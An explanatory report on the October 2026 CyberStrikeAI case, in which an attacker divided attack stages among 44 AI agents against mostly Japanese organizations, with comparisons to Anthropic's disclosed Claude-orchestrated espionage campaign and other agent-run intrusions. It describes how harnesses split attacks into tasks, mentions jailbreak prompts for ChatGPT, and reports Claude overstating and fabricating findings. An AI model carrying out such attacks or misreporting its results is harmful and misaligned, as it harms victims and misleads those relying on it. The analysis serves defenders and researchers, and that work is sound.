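# How CyberStrikeAI divided attacks on Japanese organizations among 44 AI agents

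## The attacks, the tool and the report that disclosed them

In October 2026 an attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source program for testing computer security, to divide the work of attacking organizations among 44 AI agents. Most of the identifiable targets were in Japan. Joseph C Chen and Bakuei Matsukawa of the security company Trend Micro disclosed the case on October 23 in *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), whose English title is *Not Only ARTEX*. The agents' tasks ranged from reconnaissance to stealing data and writing reports on the results, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

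### Agents, operators and permission

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task someone has given it, choosing its own steps along the way. If a company asks an agent to find out why its website is slow, the agent might read the server's logs, find that one page takes ten seconds to load, test that page and use the result to decide what to check next. A simple chatbot would give the company a list of things to try. TrendAI, the Trend Micro unit for business customers that published the October report, similarly describes agents as acting without waiting for detailed instructions, running the tools connected to them and sometimes working with other agents to finish a task.

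To run its tests, the model needs a harness, which is software that hands out tasks, runs tools and collects results. In the website example, the harness starts the test the model requests and returns the outcome. If there are several agents, the harness can have one read the logs while another examines the database, and it keeps their findings in one place. A harness can give the same model many separate tasks, so 44 agents don't require 44 different models.

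The operator is the person or group running an attack, and may have written none of the software used. Chen and Matsukawa use the term "attack platform" for the whole server environment from which an operator works. A simple one might be a single rented server with some programs for probing websites, a list of companies to probe, a folder of results and a history of the commands typed. The term applies whether a skilled person does nearly everything by hand or agents run the whole process.

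Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A bank might hire testers to spend two weeks trying to break into its online banking service. The contract lists which systems they may attack and when, and afterward the testers report the weaknesses they found so that the bank can fix them.

Penetration testing differs from a crime in that the system's owner has consented to it. The same program that checks a consenting bank's server for weak passwords can do so on the server of a company that has not consented. A firm that sells testing software can vet its customers and close their accounts, but an open-source developer has little such control, because anyone may copy the program and change it, including any safeguards. Defenders can also have trouble telling tests from attacks. After investigating an attack in early 2026, Amazon's security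 team wrote in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) that penetration testers widely use the same open-source tools as the attacker, so finding them on a network does not by itself prove a break-in.

Security researchers divide an intrusion into stages. Reconnaissance is gathering information about a target. Validation is checking whether a suspected weakness is real, for example whether a company's server actually has a flaw known to affect a certain version of a program. Exploitation is using the weakness. If it succeeds, the result is a compromise, meaning unauthorized access or control. The attacker may then set up command and control, a channel for directing the compromised system from outside, and persistence, a way of keeping access after the first break-in. Exfiltration is copying data out of the victim's systems.

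In the CyberStrikeAI case, Trend Micro counted at least 19 identifiable organizations, at least 16 of them in Japan, based on validation rather than compromise. An organization can be on that list without anyone having got into its systems.

### CyberStrikeAI before October 2026

A developer who uses the alias Ed1s0nZ put CyberStrikeAI online on November 8, 2025. That date comes from *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* by Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic for signs of attacks. The program uses AI to direct more than 100 existing security tools. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that the developer described everything on the account as "purely for research and learning". The same developer has also published a ransomware program and prompts for getting ChatGPT past its restrictions. Security researchers sometimes write such things for study, so these projects do not establish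 how Ed1s0nZ meant CyberStrikeAI to be used.

The tool's first widely reported misuse began about two months after its release. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries. FortiGate devices are firewalls made by Fortinet that stand between an organization's internal network and the internet. The attacker got in through management pages that were open to the internet and had weak passwords and no second login check. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the product. It judged that the attacker was probably one person or a small group seeking money, with limited skill, and that commercial AI services had made the scale of the campaign possible.

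Team Cymru linked CyberStrikeAI to the campaign by examining a server address that Amazon had shared. Amazon itself did not name the tool. Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI running on the server, and traffic records showed communication between the server and FortiGate devices. This is good evidence that the attacker had the tool on a machine used in the campaign, but it does not establish how many of the 600 break-ins, if any, depended on it. Amazon described much other software that the attacker had, including scripts written with the help of AI services. Team Cymru last saw CyberStrikeAI on the server on January 30, almost three weeks before the campaign ended. The Hacker News therefore went further than the evidence when it wrote that the attacker had used the platform to execute the attacks.

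Use of the tool was growing in those weeks. Team Cymru counted 21 internet addresses running CyberStrikeAI from January 20 to February 26. Sixteen were in China, Singapore and Hong Kong, and one was in Japan. Some may have belonged to legitimate testers, since the count shows only that the software was running. Team Cymru expected adoption to accelerate, especially among Chinese-speaking attackers.

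Team Cymru also assessed, based on contacts visible online, that the developer has some ties to the Chinese government. In December 2025 Ed1s0nZ shared CyberStrikeAI with a project of Knownsec 404, which belongs to a Chinese security company that other researchers have linked to the Ministry of State Security and the army. In January 2026 the developer added to a public profile an award from a national vulnerability database that the ministry oversees, and later removed it. Team Cymru read the removal as a possible attempt to hide the tie. This evidence is circumstantial and concerns the developer rather than the people who use the program. The FortiGate attacker spoke Russian, and AWS knew of no link between the attacker and a state-backed group. Because anyone can download CyberStrikeAI, its presence on two servers is also weak evidence that the same operator controlled both.

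### The data leaks in Japan and ARTEX

CyberStrikeAI reached the Japanese news while companies and other organizations in Japan were reporting a run of data thefts from their web systems, in which AI was already suspected of playing a part. *【2026年最新】サイバー攻撃・情報漏洩の事例まとめ 事業停止・SaaS・認証・AI悪用から見る企業リスク* (Mimura, 2026) covers 31 of that year's incidents in Japan. Those in September and October involved, among others, the restaurant chain Yakiniku King, customer accounts at the convenience-store chain Lawson, and the business news service NewsPicks. On October 14, GMO Research & AI confirmed that outsiders had taken 894,082 items of personal information from its survey service infoQ (Mimura, *GMOリサーチ＆AI「infoQ」89万4,082件の個人情報漏洩 確定、ポイント不正交換611件*, 2026). The company cancelled every member's password and promised to compensate members for 611 fraudulent exchanges of reward points. No published evidence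 connects these cases with CyberStrikeAI.

Japan's National Cybersecurity Office said on October 26 that leaks caused by cyberattacks had risen sharply in 2026, as had the number of leaks involving a million records or more. According to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026), the office thought it possible that attackers had used AI to research their targets and to break in, and warned that similar attacks could continue.

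At first, AI involvement was inferred from the pattern of attacks. Specialists from three companies, Macnica, Itochu Cyber & Intelligence and Secure Sky Technology, pooled what they knew in early October. Inoue (2026) reported on October 8, in *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」*, that they found the situation abnormal and thought the misuse of AI was harder to deny than to accept. More direct evidence followed within two weeks.

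It came from the security company GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae. On October 14 the company had written that logs from its investigations of break-ins pointed to AI as the likely attacker. It then examined the infrastructure behind the attacks and found ARTEX, an AI system for autonomous penetration testing. GMO announced this on October 19 in *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026). The second finding is much stronger than the first because GMO found the software itself on the attacking side, while investigators working from logs have to guess what caused the behavior they see.

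The infrastructure GMO examined targeted about 20 Japanese companies, nine of which ran websites in the same line of business. As far as GMO could observe, almost all the targets were in Japan. ARTEX had already been used in attacks on South Korean financial institutions, which CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) disclosed on October 7. From the two investigations, GMO concluded that the attackers choose a country and an industry for each campaign and prepare separate servers for it.

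Following that idea, GMO found six more attack servers aimed almost entirely at Japanese companies. Each targeted a different mix of industries. One concentrated on insurance and finance, another on education, gifts and printing, and others on online shops, retail or marketing. GMO described all six as using AI but did not say that each one used ARTEX.

Eight of the Japanese companies that GMO confirmed as targets had already announced data leaks in September or October. GMO took this as a sign that a single group was behind several of the incidents, and it passed its findings to law enforcement. The overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, but GMO did not publish evidence tying each leak to a particular server, and a company attacked by one group may lose its data to another.

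By mid-November, a wider search by JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination center for computer security incidents, and its overseas partners had found around 1,000 servers that they suspected of serving as bases for AI-driven attacks since October. Most of them hosted AI platforms such as ARTEX, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). The center was tracking 600 to 700 of the servers. The count does not show how many companies lost data or how many of the servers, if any, ran CyberStrikeAI.

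ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI are different AI tools for penetration testing. Both come from China (for ARTEX, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026)), and attackers used both against Japanese companies in the same autumn. GMO's ARTEX case involved about 20 companies and Trend Micro's CyberStrikeAI case involved at least 19 organizations, but these were separate investigations of separate attacks. GMO's finding that eight targets had suffered leaks is therefore not evidence of what CyberStrikeAI's 44 agents achieved.

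### The report of October 23

Chen and Matsukawa chose their title with the ARTEX news in mind. Four days after GMO's announcement, they wanted to show that other attackers were also using AI against Japan in other ways. They analyzed three attack platforms that operators had left exposed. The servers held tools, scripts, target lists, results, logs and command histories. The Hacker News reported that the researchers considered all three distinct from the published ARTEX attacks and had no evidence that they shared an operator.

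Material of this kind gives an unusually close view of how an attacker works, because the operator did not prepare it for outsiders to read. However, it comes only from the attacker's side. A log on the attacker's server can record that a tool reported success, but confirming what happened inside the target may require records that only the target has.

The two researchers sorted the three cases by how much of the work AI did. In an AI-driven attack, AI runs the whole process. In an AI-assisted attack, a human leads and AI helps with planning and making tools. In limited AI use, AI only helps to write the operator's tools and scripts. CyberStrikeAI, the first case, was the only AI-driven one; the second was AI-assisted and the third showed limited use. The CyberStrikeAI activity fell within a short period in October 2026, and Trend Micro published its account within weeks. The operator had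 also targeted organizations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

In their introduction, Chen and Matsukawa accepted that attackers were using AI against Japanese organizations, but argued that its role varied widely from case to case. They added that attackers still entered through outdated systems exposed to the internet and through faulty settings.

Other outlets soon repeated the figure of 44 agents, including The Hacker News and, in the Japanese trade press, TECH+ in *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026). Both articles summarize Trend Micro's findings, so they do not independently confirm the number.

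## Which tasks the 44 agents divided among them

The Hacker News lists eight stages in the work the 44 agents shared: reconnaissance, vulnerability discovery, validation, exploitation, command and control, persistence, exfiltration and reporting. Journalists have not described any individual agent's role.

TECH+ gives almost the same list but omits command and control. The longer list is probably right. The introduction to Trend Micro's report includes command and control among the tasks that the most automated of its three cases handled, and Trend Micro labels the CyberStrikeAI case as a harness that covers the whole process.

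### The eight stages

An attacker who has chosen a company often knows little more than its name and main website. The attacker uses reconnaissance to find the company's other systems on the internet and the software they run. For a chain of shops, these systems might include the online store, a staff login page and an old campaign site that nobody has updated in years.

Vulnerability discovery searches that list for possible weaknesses. For example, the old campaign site may appear to run a version of a program with a publicly known flaw, but the chain may have fixed the flaw without changing the version number that outsiders see. The stage therefore produces a list of possible weaknesses to check, some of which will be false alarms.

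Validation checks the listed weaknesses against the real system. If the campaign site has been repaired, it drops off the list, and the remaining weaknesses go on to the next stage. Trend Micro's count of at least 19 organizations comes from validation. The published accounts give specific results only for validation and reporting.

The later stages depend on access to a system or its data, gained by exploiting a confirmed weakness. If exploitation fails, those stages cannot proceed against that target.

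After breaking into the campaign site's server, the attacker may still have no way to send it further instructions, so command and control comes next. Persistence matters because the attacker could lose access, for example if the server restarts or the chain's staff fix the original weakness. Both give the attacker more time to look for data worth taking.

If a weakness in the online store exposes the customer database directly, an attacker may be able to copy the data without staying in the system. So although the platform could cover all eight stages, a particular attack might skip some of them.

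After exfiltration, the attacker has the data and, if the platform keeps records, a note of where it came from. The reporting stage then gathers the results of the earlier stages into a document, which the operator reads in an attack. A testing tool would include this stage because the document is what the client pays for in a legitimate penetration test.

The Hacker News and TECH+ report that the platform automated the stages from exploitation to exfiltration, but neither describes an agent carrying out any of these stages against a particular organization. The workflow shows what the operator had prepared to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of the agents doing it.

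### Forms and login pages in Japanese

The platform could also generate forms and fake login pages in Japanese. A fake login page imitates a real one and sends the attacker any username and password a visitor enters. A form can collect other information the same way, such as a name or card number.

Neither outlet assigns these pages to one of the eight stages. TECH+ describes them as a function of the platform, and The Hacker News mentions them alongside the division of work among the agents. Stolen passwords could help an attacker get into a system or return to it later, so the pages' purpose does not show which stage they belonged to.

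The function fits the list of targets, since a page in Japanese is most useful against people who read Japanese. But neither article reports that the operator put any such page online or that anyone entered a password on one.

### One format for every target

The server held a separate report on each of the 19 or more organizations. All the reports followed the same format, and each came with an index of the evidence for its findings.

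Trend Micro concluded that the documents were "outputs of a structured process run by the platform" rather than notes an operator made along the way. It based this on how people usually keep notes. Someone working through 19 organizations by hand would probably write a page about a promising target and a line about a dull one, use private abbreviations, and leave some files unlabeled. Software can easily produce the same kind of document for every organization and index the evidence each time, but a person would find this tedious. The operator was also active for only a short period, which left less time to do it by hand.

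Orderly files alone do not show that AI agents ran an attack, because a careful person could also produce them. In the third case in Trend Micro's report, AI only helped to write tools and scripts, and the researchers described an experienced operator with "established practices for automation and evidence management". The inference that agents ran the attack is stronger in the CyberStrikeAI case because the researchers also found the platform itself, and automated reporting was one of its stages.

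The uniform format is better evidence of automation than of intelligence. Ordinary security scanners, which have no language model, have long produced a standard report for each system they examine. The reports are consistent with agents having done the analysis, but a simple program could have put the agents' results into that format. The format also doesn't show whether people chose the targets or approved each step.

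It also doesn't show whether the findings were correct. A language model can write a well-organized report about a weakness that doesn't exist. The index makes such a mistake easier to catch if the evidence it lists is real and someone checks it.

### What the number 44 counts

The number of agents is ambiguous. The platform may have had 44 defined roles, 44 agents running at once, or 44 agents set up in advance, of which only some ever ran.

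Published reports best support the view that the agents were divided by role. The Hacker News wrote that the work was delegated among 44 agents that handled various aspects of the attack, and TECH+ wrote that the attacker had 44 agents share the tasks. Neither establishes that each agent had a different role, because several could have done the same job for different targets.

Neither article gives evidence that all 44 agents ran at the same time. They could have divided the work and still done it one after another. Finding out how many ran at once would require each agent's start and stop times.

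Some of the 44 agents may never have run. Both outlets write as if all of them took part, but a journalist could write that knowing only that the platform had 44 agents set up. Neither outlet explains which records the figure came from. Logs or results could show which agents did any work, but a list of settings could show only how many existed.

The agents' roles cannot be inferred from the eight stages either, because the coverage does not indicate whether the operator spread the agents evenly or kept each one to a single stage. According to The Hacker News, it is also unknown which AI models the attackers used.

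### Whether more agents make a more capable system

Trend Micro wrote of the attacks it studied that "AI has increased the attackers' workforce". Research on ordinary tasks gives reasons to doubt that 44 agents could do far more than one, so the number of agents may be a poor measure of that increase.

Some evidence favors teams of agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) compared a single agent with a team in which a lead agent gave the others parts of a research question. The team scored 90.2% higher on the company's internal test of research tasks. In one example, the team found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by splitting up the search, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

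However, the team also used more computing. Anthropic found that single agents typically used about four times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, while systems with several agents used about 15 times as many. Some of the team's advantage may therefore have come from the extra computing rather than from dividing the work. To measure the effect of dividing the work, researchers have to give the single agent and the team the same token limit.

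*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in which the agents worked separately, followed a lead agent, consulted each other, or both followed a lead agent and consulted each other. The study tested 180 combinations of arrangement, model and task, keeping the tools and token budgets comparable. The tasks covered financial analysis, web research, office work and planning in a game.

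The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs, a team with a lead agent scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. In the planning game, where each move changes what the player can do next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. The teams used part of their fixed budget to communicate, which left less for the task.

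By the researchers' measure, agents that worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a lead agent coordinated them. Adding agents can therefore add errors, especially if nothing checks their work before the system combines it.

Neither study involved security tasks, and both used models from 2025, so their percentages cannot be applied to CyberStrikeAI. They do show that the number of agents is a poor measure of what a system can do. A platform with 44 agents might be more capable than one with a single agent, about as capable but faster, or worse at some tasks. Finding out would require comparing the two on the same tasks with the same model and budget, and neither The Hacker News nor TECH+ reports such a comparison for CyberStrikeAI.

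## How much the agents did without a human

Trend Micro called the CyberStrikeAI case AI-driven, meaning that AI ran the whole process. But an attack can run by itself for hours and still follow a person's decisions at every important point. "Autonomous" can mean that a system runs without anyone typing commands, works out its own next step, or picks its own targets and goals. There is good evidence that CyberStrikeAI ran steps by itself, indirect evidence that it chose its next steps, and little evidence that it chose its targets.

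### What "autonomous" can mean

A program that backs up a company's files every night runs without anyone typing commands, but it makes no decisions. It copies the same folders in the same order, and if one is missing, it does what its programmer specified. Ordinary security scanners work in much the same way.

CyberStrikeAI almost certainly had at least this kind of autonomy, because The Hacker News describes a repeatable workflow and the reports on its targets were uniform. The evidence that the agents worked unattended is strongest for validation and reporting, the only stages with published results.

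Trend Micro's *TrendAI Reports Nation State Activity in H1 2026 APT Activity Roundup* (2026) mentions an agent that independently carried out reconnaissance inside a target's network and moved from one compromised system to others (lateral movement).

CyberStrikeAI's agents probably made some choices of this kind, because an agent, unlike a scanner, reacts to results. It is unclear how much they chose. A repeatable workflow suggests that the harness fixed the order of the stages, and the agents may have decided only smaller things, such as which suspected weakness to check first. A log of an agent changing its plan after a failed check would be direct evidence of such choices, but The Hacker News doesn't report one.

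A person probably chose at least the country to target. A system searching the whole internet would be unlikely to pick targets mostly in Japan, and the platform could produce fake login pages in Japanese, which also suggests that the choice was deliberate. GMO inferred that each campaign in the separate ARTEX attacks had a chosen country and industry, and the simplest explanation is that people set those limits.

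It is harder to tell who picked the individual organizations. The operator might have typed in each name, or given the platform a country and let it find organizations with weak systems. Trend Micro found target lists on the servers it studied, but either the operator or an automated search could have produced them. The Hacker News does not report who chose the targets, or whether a person approved any step before the agents took it.

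The agents' ultimate goal is also unknown. The platform could steal data, which the operator may have wanted for sale, extortion or espionage. Nothing published suggests that the agents set that goal themselves.

### Trend Micro's three levels

Trend Micro's other two cases involved less AI. It classed one, a 24-day campaign in August and September 2026, as AI-assisted. A human led the attack and used a language model to plan and build tools faster.

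According to The Hacker News, the campaign's infrastructure was designed to target AI workflow platforms, which companies use to connect models to their other software, and inference services, which run models for customers. The operator wanted a large amount of cheap computing power for running trained models. Someone with access to another company's AI service can run models at that company's expense.

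One intrusion in this campaign targeted a digital map server that its owner had left on the internet with default credentials, the username and password a product comes with. The attacker took land and commercial records, Windows credentials and email data. Breaking in with a default password requires little skill and no AI, so the model's help with planning may have mattered little to this theft.

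In the third case, which Trend Micro classed as limited AI use, an experienced operator ran at least six campaigns from January to October 2026. The campaigns targeted Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha edge devices, which sit between an organization's network and the internet. The operator relied on published vulnerabilities, the devices' own management functions and credentials stored in configuration files. Other targets were exposed VPN devices, which let staff connect from outside, and servers running WebLogic, a program for hosting business applications.

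The Hacker News describes these attacks as opportunistic. The operator's lists of WebLogic servers included organizations in the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia. Such a wide spread of targets does not show that AI chose them, because an experienced person with ordinary scripts can also attack whatever is exposed.

Trend Micro's heading for the third case refers to traces of AI left in the making of the operator's tools. Such traces can include long explanatory comments in the code. They are evidence that the operator used AI for programming, but they don't rule out other uses. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice on a personal laptop, for example, leaves no trace of the conversation on the attack server. The lowest level is therefore best read as the minimum extent of the operator's AI use.

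The levels measure AI's share of the work and are a poor guide to harm. Of the three cases, The Hacker News describes data taken from a particular server only in the AI-assisted one. The operator who used AI least was active for about ten months, much longer than the burst of CyberStrikeAI activity.

Not every attacker moves through the levels in order. In the autumn of 2026 attackers were using AI against Japan at all three levels, and the experienced operator had managed with limited help since January. In May 2026, Trend Micro's *自律型AIによる攻撃は始まっている* described AI's role in attacks as having moved from assistance, such as writing convincing scam emails, toward autonomy, which may be true of the most advanced attacks.

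Figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also suggest that AI helps more often with preparing an intrusion than with its later parts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) summarizes *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* by Guru, Moix and Klein (2026). Of the 832 accounts studied, 560 (67.3%) used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to help with lateral movement.

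These percentages cannot be converted into Trend Micro's levels, because the 67.3% of accounts that used Claude for preparation would include any that used it for an entire attack. The figures also cover only accounts that Anthropic had found and studied.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

The best-documented case of an attack run mostly by AI is from a year earlier. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, attributed it to a Chinese state-backed group, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

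The attackers built a harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After a person entered a target, the harness had Claude split the attack into smaller tasks and give them to other Claude agents. The harness also tracked progress, moved the attack from one phase to the next and collected the results. Claude had considerable freedom within a phase. In one network, without human guidance, it found internal services, mapped the connections between systems and identified the valuable databases.

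Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work of the attack and that humans contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. It based this estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person to direct one at a time. Anthropic first published the rate as thousands per second and corrected it the next day.

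Anthropic did not explain how it counted a unit of work for this estimate, and it could see only what the attackers did with Claude. It also found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams. The count would not include any work those teams did without Claude.

Humans did a small share of the work, but they made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, then approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final selection of data to take. Anthropic said they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

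The full report gives two examples of how little time the human spent. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, preparing to use it and exploring the system behind it, while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploitation. In the other, Claude worked on a victim's database for two to six hours, and the human took five to 20 minutes to approve what to take. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter runs, the human's share of the total time was about 3% to 5%.

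Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A person who reviews an agent's work before each major step may be catching errors as much as keeping control.

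Trend Micro seems to place this campaign at or near the top of its scale. Its *AI主導のサイバー攻撃時代における企業防御の再定義* describes the campaign as AI-led, with minimal manual work. That fairly describes who did the work. But people chose the targets and could have stopped each attack at several points, so the definition of the middle level, "a human leads with AI help", also describes part of the campaign.

The same could be true of CyberStrikeAI. Its operator was active for only a short period, but going by Anthropic's figures, a person could still have had time to approve the agents' work. Even if each of the 19 organizations had required six decisions of 20 minutes each, one person could have made them all in 38 hours. Nobody has reported that CyberStrikeAI's operator worked this way, so this is only an illustration of how a fast, largely automated attack could still have human approval throughout.

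### Two campaigns in Latin America

Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* (2026) describes two campaigns in which agents worked inside victims' networks. In one, a Spanish-speaking attacker whose agent used Claude broke into six government bodies in Mexico, by Trend Micro's count, between December 27, 2025 and January 4, 2026. The attacker stole data from some of them.

The extent of the damage is disputed. *高度なサイバー攻撃キャンペーンにおけるAI悪用によるスケール化のインパクトと対策* (Sasaki, 2026), a paper for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, discusses press reports of what appears to be the same campaign. Mexico's electoral institute and the state of Jalisco were named as victims, but both denied that attackers had breached them. As of May 2026, the Mexican government had published no details.

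Much more is known about how the attackers worked with the agent, because they left their conversations with it exposed on a server. The agent set up connections into victims' networks, searched for credentials, explored databases and copied data. Yet Trend Micro concluded that the attackers "didn't fully delegate operations to the AI agent". They gave it tasks, watched it, and interrupted to correct it when it went in a direction they didn't want.

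That places the Mexican campaign at the middle level, along with the August and September campaign against Japan, though the two have little in common beyond human leadership. In the Japanese case, Trend Micro described a model that helped a person plan and build tools. In Mexico, the agent carried out much of the intrusion itself.

The Mexican attackers also kept a separate folder for each victim, where the agent recorded its work and everything it had collected. The agent could later read these files to resume an unfinished task. Claude kept similar records in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed. Humans were closely involved at important points in both operations, so the orderly files for each target in the CyberStrikeAI case are weak evidence that nobody was supervising.

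Trend Micro identified the other campaign in April 2026. A Portuguese-speaking attacker targeted financial organizations in Brazil and used an agent for many of the same tasks. Some of the attack scripts contained descriptions of the agent's reasoning and decisions. The agent had apparently written these scripts during the attack to complete small parts of a larger task. This is better evidence of a system choosing its next steps than anything published about CyberStrikeAI.

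Trend Micro's evidence does not establish that the Brazilian campaign had less human control than the Mexican one. In Mexico, Trend Micro could read the attacker's instructions and corrections. Its account of Brazil relies on scripts and programs, which would not normally record a person intervening. If investigators had found only the Mexican agent's scripts, they might have thought that campaign was more autonomous than it was.

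Some attacks failed because the agents found no way to go further into a network. This can happen even when a system has a lot of freedom to choose its next step.

### Where the levels blur

Anthropic's case and the Mexican campaign show that AI's share of the work and a human's control over it can vary independently. The difference is easy to see in another Trend Micro investigation, *侵害までわずか6分* (2026), which analyzed more than 200 logs from a Russian-speaking attacker's sessions with Gemini CLI, a Google tool that runs an AI agent from a command line. From March 19 to April 21, 2026, the attacker used the tool to run a botnet, a group of compromised computers under one person's control.

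The attacker did only 11% of the work. The agent designed, wrote, installed and repaired the software, and it moved the botnet to a new command-and-control server in six minutes. But the attacker gave it instructions in everyday Russian. The division of work resembles the case Anthropic disclosed, though the day-to-day direction is closer to that of the Mexican campaign.

The agent also suggested 59 improvements that nobody had asked for. This is a small step toward a system that sets its own goals, though the attacker still decided whether to adopt them. If the attacker usually accepted the suggestions without much thought, the agent had more influence than its formal role implies, but the count doesn't show how often they were accepted or ignored.

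Sophos' *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company found about a dozen agents working together to build and test malware, each on its own virtual machine. They reduced weeks of repetitive manual work to days. The agents' operator later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data.

AI was reportedly used only to make tools, which would put the case at Trend Micro's lowest level. But the agents repeatedly tested and improved their work, with far more independence than a chatbot that writes a script on request. An attack can therefore involve limited AI use during the break-in even if the development of its tools was highly automated.

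Trend Micro's levels work well for their intended purpose of distinguishing a platform built to run an entire attack from a person who used AI to write some scripts, a difference that news coverage of "AI attacks" can easily hide. They are less useful for measuring autonomy, because an investigator would need to establish, for each stage, who did the work, who chose the next step and whether a person had to approve it. CyberStrikeAI's place at the top level covers only part of this, mainly who did the work.

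### The AI models behind the attacks on Japan

The AI models used in the three Japanese cases are unknown, so it is impossible to judge whether an AI company could have stopped the attacks. When Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign, it banned the accounts involved, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It could do so because the attackers were using its service. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on rented computers or their own, where its developer cannot see the requests or close an account.

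Nobody can therefore conclude from the Japanese cases that a particular company's safeguards failed, or that stricter safeguards would have helped. CyberStrikeAI's developer appears to have ties to China, but that doesn't show that the attacks used Chinese models, because a program that directs AI models can use models from another country.

The missing information also makes it harder to estimate how much of the work humans did. Anthropic's figure of 80% to 90% came from its records of requests to Claude, and Trend Micro's figure of 11% came from an attacker's session logs. No comparable percentage has appeared for CyberStrikeAI, and neither of those figures would be a reliable estimate for it because the platform, the operator and possibly the model were different.

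Claude's errors in 2025 show that an agent can report success when it has failed, but they can't be used to estimate how often CyberStrikeAI's agents did so, because a newer model might make fewer such errors and a small model chosen because it was cheap might make more. The 44 agents may not all have used the same model. In the Mexican case, according to Sasaki, one person used both Claude and ChatGPT in the same campaign.

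Stolen computing capacity could make the models even harder to trace. If an attacker ran agents through a victim's account with an AI service, the provider's records would lead first to the victim. The operator of the August and September campaign was looking for this kind of capacity, but there is no evidence that CyberStrikeAI's operator used any, or that the two operators were the same person.

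## What the evidence shows about victims and stolen data

The published findings indicate that the attack platform checked at least 19 organizations for weaknesses, but they do not establish that Japanese organizations lost data. A TECH+ headline could suggest otherwise, because it said that 44 AI agents had automated attacks on Japanese organizations from reconnaissance to information theft.

### Capability, scanning, validation and theft

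A headline about AI agents stealing data may be based on a claim that the platform can steal data, that someone scanned a target, that a check confirmed a weakness there, or that data actually left the target's systems. A retail chain could lose no data even if attackers scanned its website and confirmed a flaw in an old campaign page, for instance if the page's server held no customer records.

Most of what journalists reported about the 44 agents describes what the operator had the means to do. That includes TECH+'s headline, the fake login pages in Japanese, and how the agents divided the work, up to and including exfiltration.

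The evidence for scanning is mostly indirect. The operator had to find an organization's systems before the platform could check them for weaknesses, so some kind of scan probably came first for all 19. The Hacker News also reports that the operator targeted organizations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. "Targeted" could mean listed, subjected to an attempted break-in, or something in between, so it is safest not to assume more than a scan. The article is more specific about the third case in Trend Micro's report, where organizations in five countries appeared on the operator's lists of discovered servers.

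The only figures are for validation, meaning checks that the platform ran. The Hacker News quotes Trend Micro as reporting "validation activity" against at least 19 identifiable organizations, including at least 16 in Japan, within a short period in October 2026. The figures don't show how many checks found a real weakness, and some of the 19 organizations may have had none.

Accounts of the report describe no completed break-in or theft in the CyberStrikeAI case. The records and email that an attacker took from a map server belong to the AI-assisted case, which ran on a different platform. Trend Micro had files from both platforms and listed the kinds of data stolen in the AI-assisted case. It would have had good reason to report equally clear evidence of theft on the CyberStrikeAI server, so the absence of such a finding from these accounts weakly suggests that it found no such evidence.

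### Why 19 is not a count of victims

The count is "at least" 19 organizations because it includes only those that Trend Micro could identify. An attacker's log may record only a numerical internet address, which may belong to a hosting company with hundreds of customers. If researchers cannot tell whose website was at that address, they have to leave the organization out. The operator may also have made checks that left no record on the server.

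At least 19 organizations were checked, but there may have been no victims if every attempt to go further failed. In principle, there could also have been more than 19 victims if the operator broke into organizations that Trend Micro could not identify.

The figures do not establish Japan's share of the targets either. Sixteen out of 19 is 84%, but both numbers are minimums. If the operator had checked 30 organizations and 16 of them were Japanese, the share would be 53%. Researchers who know Japanese companies well may also find them easier to identify. It is unclear whether the 19 include the targets in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

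Announcements by victims could supply some of the missing evidence, but The Hacker News names none of the 19 organizations, so its readers cannot compare them with the companies that have reported leaks. There is good reason to withhold the names, since some of the weaknesses may still be open. The operator was active in October and the report came out on October 23, so a company that lost data in the middle of the month might not have noticed by then.

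Even if the names of the 19 organizations were public, matching one to a disclosed leak would be weak evidence by itself, because a different attacker could have caused the leak. Organizations in Japan disclose security incidents often. Trend Micro counted 607 from January to September 2026, or about 67 a month.

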